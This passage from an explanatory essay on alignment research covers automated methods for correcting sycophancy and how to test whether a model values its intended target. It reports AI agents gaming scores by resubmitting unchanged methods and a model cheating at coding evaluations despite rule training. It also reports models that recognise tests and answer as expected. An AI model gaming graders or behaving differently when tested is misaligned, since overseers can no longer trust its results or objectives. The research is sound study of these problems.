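A model that goes from 40 to 55 out of 100 closes a quarter of the gap to 100. For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark that the AI agents had never optimized for. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly kept working in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

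Nearly all the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own answers that had not flattered the user. The model could therefore already produce the intended behaviour, and training made it more common. In two sycophancy runs with the full set-up, the agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also had one Anthropic model write training data for an early version of another, Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the released version.

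These are improvements in behaviour on tests, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether they last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An experiment in which Khursheed and colleagues induced cheating is a reason for caution. They mixed questions about their rules, including the rule against gaming evaluations, into about a quarter of the training on coding tasks and rewarded answers that followed the rules, but the model cheated at coding just as much.

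The 2 per cent of levels with a moved coin probably worked because, in those levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end were different outcomes within the game itself. Questions about cheating do not distinguish honest code from code that passes by cheating. A developer would need coding tasks in which honest work receives more reward than cheating, which requires being able to detect the cheating.

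The AI agents that did the correcting also had unintended goals. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods they reported came from a cheating attempt.

### How to test for the target alone

If the grader rewards honesty, training cannot distinguish a model that values honesty from one that values approval. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem formally. If the training situations fit both the intended objective and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the different one in other situations.

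More tests of the same kind do not remove the ambiguity, and capable models can recognise that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe models that noticed a conflict between a grader and a user in their instructions and sided with the user because they took this to be the expected answer. The researchers therefore taught the models beliefs through documents instead of stating them in the task.

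A proper target test is easy to design in a simple game. A CoinRun level could split into two equally long and equally safe branches that rejoin further on, with a coin on one of them. If the experimenter swaps the coin between the branches over many runs, an agent that wants only to go right should take the coin's branch about half the time. An agent that gives the coin any noticeable weight should take it more often. Touching the coin ended the level in training, but it must not do so in this test, because an agent that valued both the coin and going right might then avoid the coin to keep running.

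For a language model, the experimenter could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues. Two copies of the model would learn that the grader scores two coding styles equally. One copy would also learn that users prefer the first style, and the other that users prefer the second. If the copies then wrote code in different styles, the users' preference would have some influence apart from the grader's score.

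The documents would have to state explicitly that the grader is indifferent. In their early experiments, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference at a time, and models assumed that the other parties shared it.

Even then, a model might follow the users' preference because it expected praise from them or approval from its developers. The experimenter would have to make those expectations equal too, for example by teaching both copies that users never find out which model wrote the code and that developers never check. If the copies still behaved differently, that would be the best evidence yet that a model cared about what users wanted for its own sake. If they behaved the same, the model might still give users' wishes some weight, but only in matters more important than coding style.
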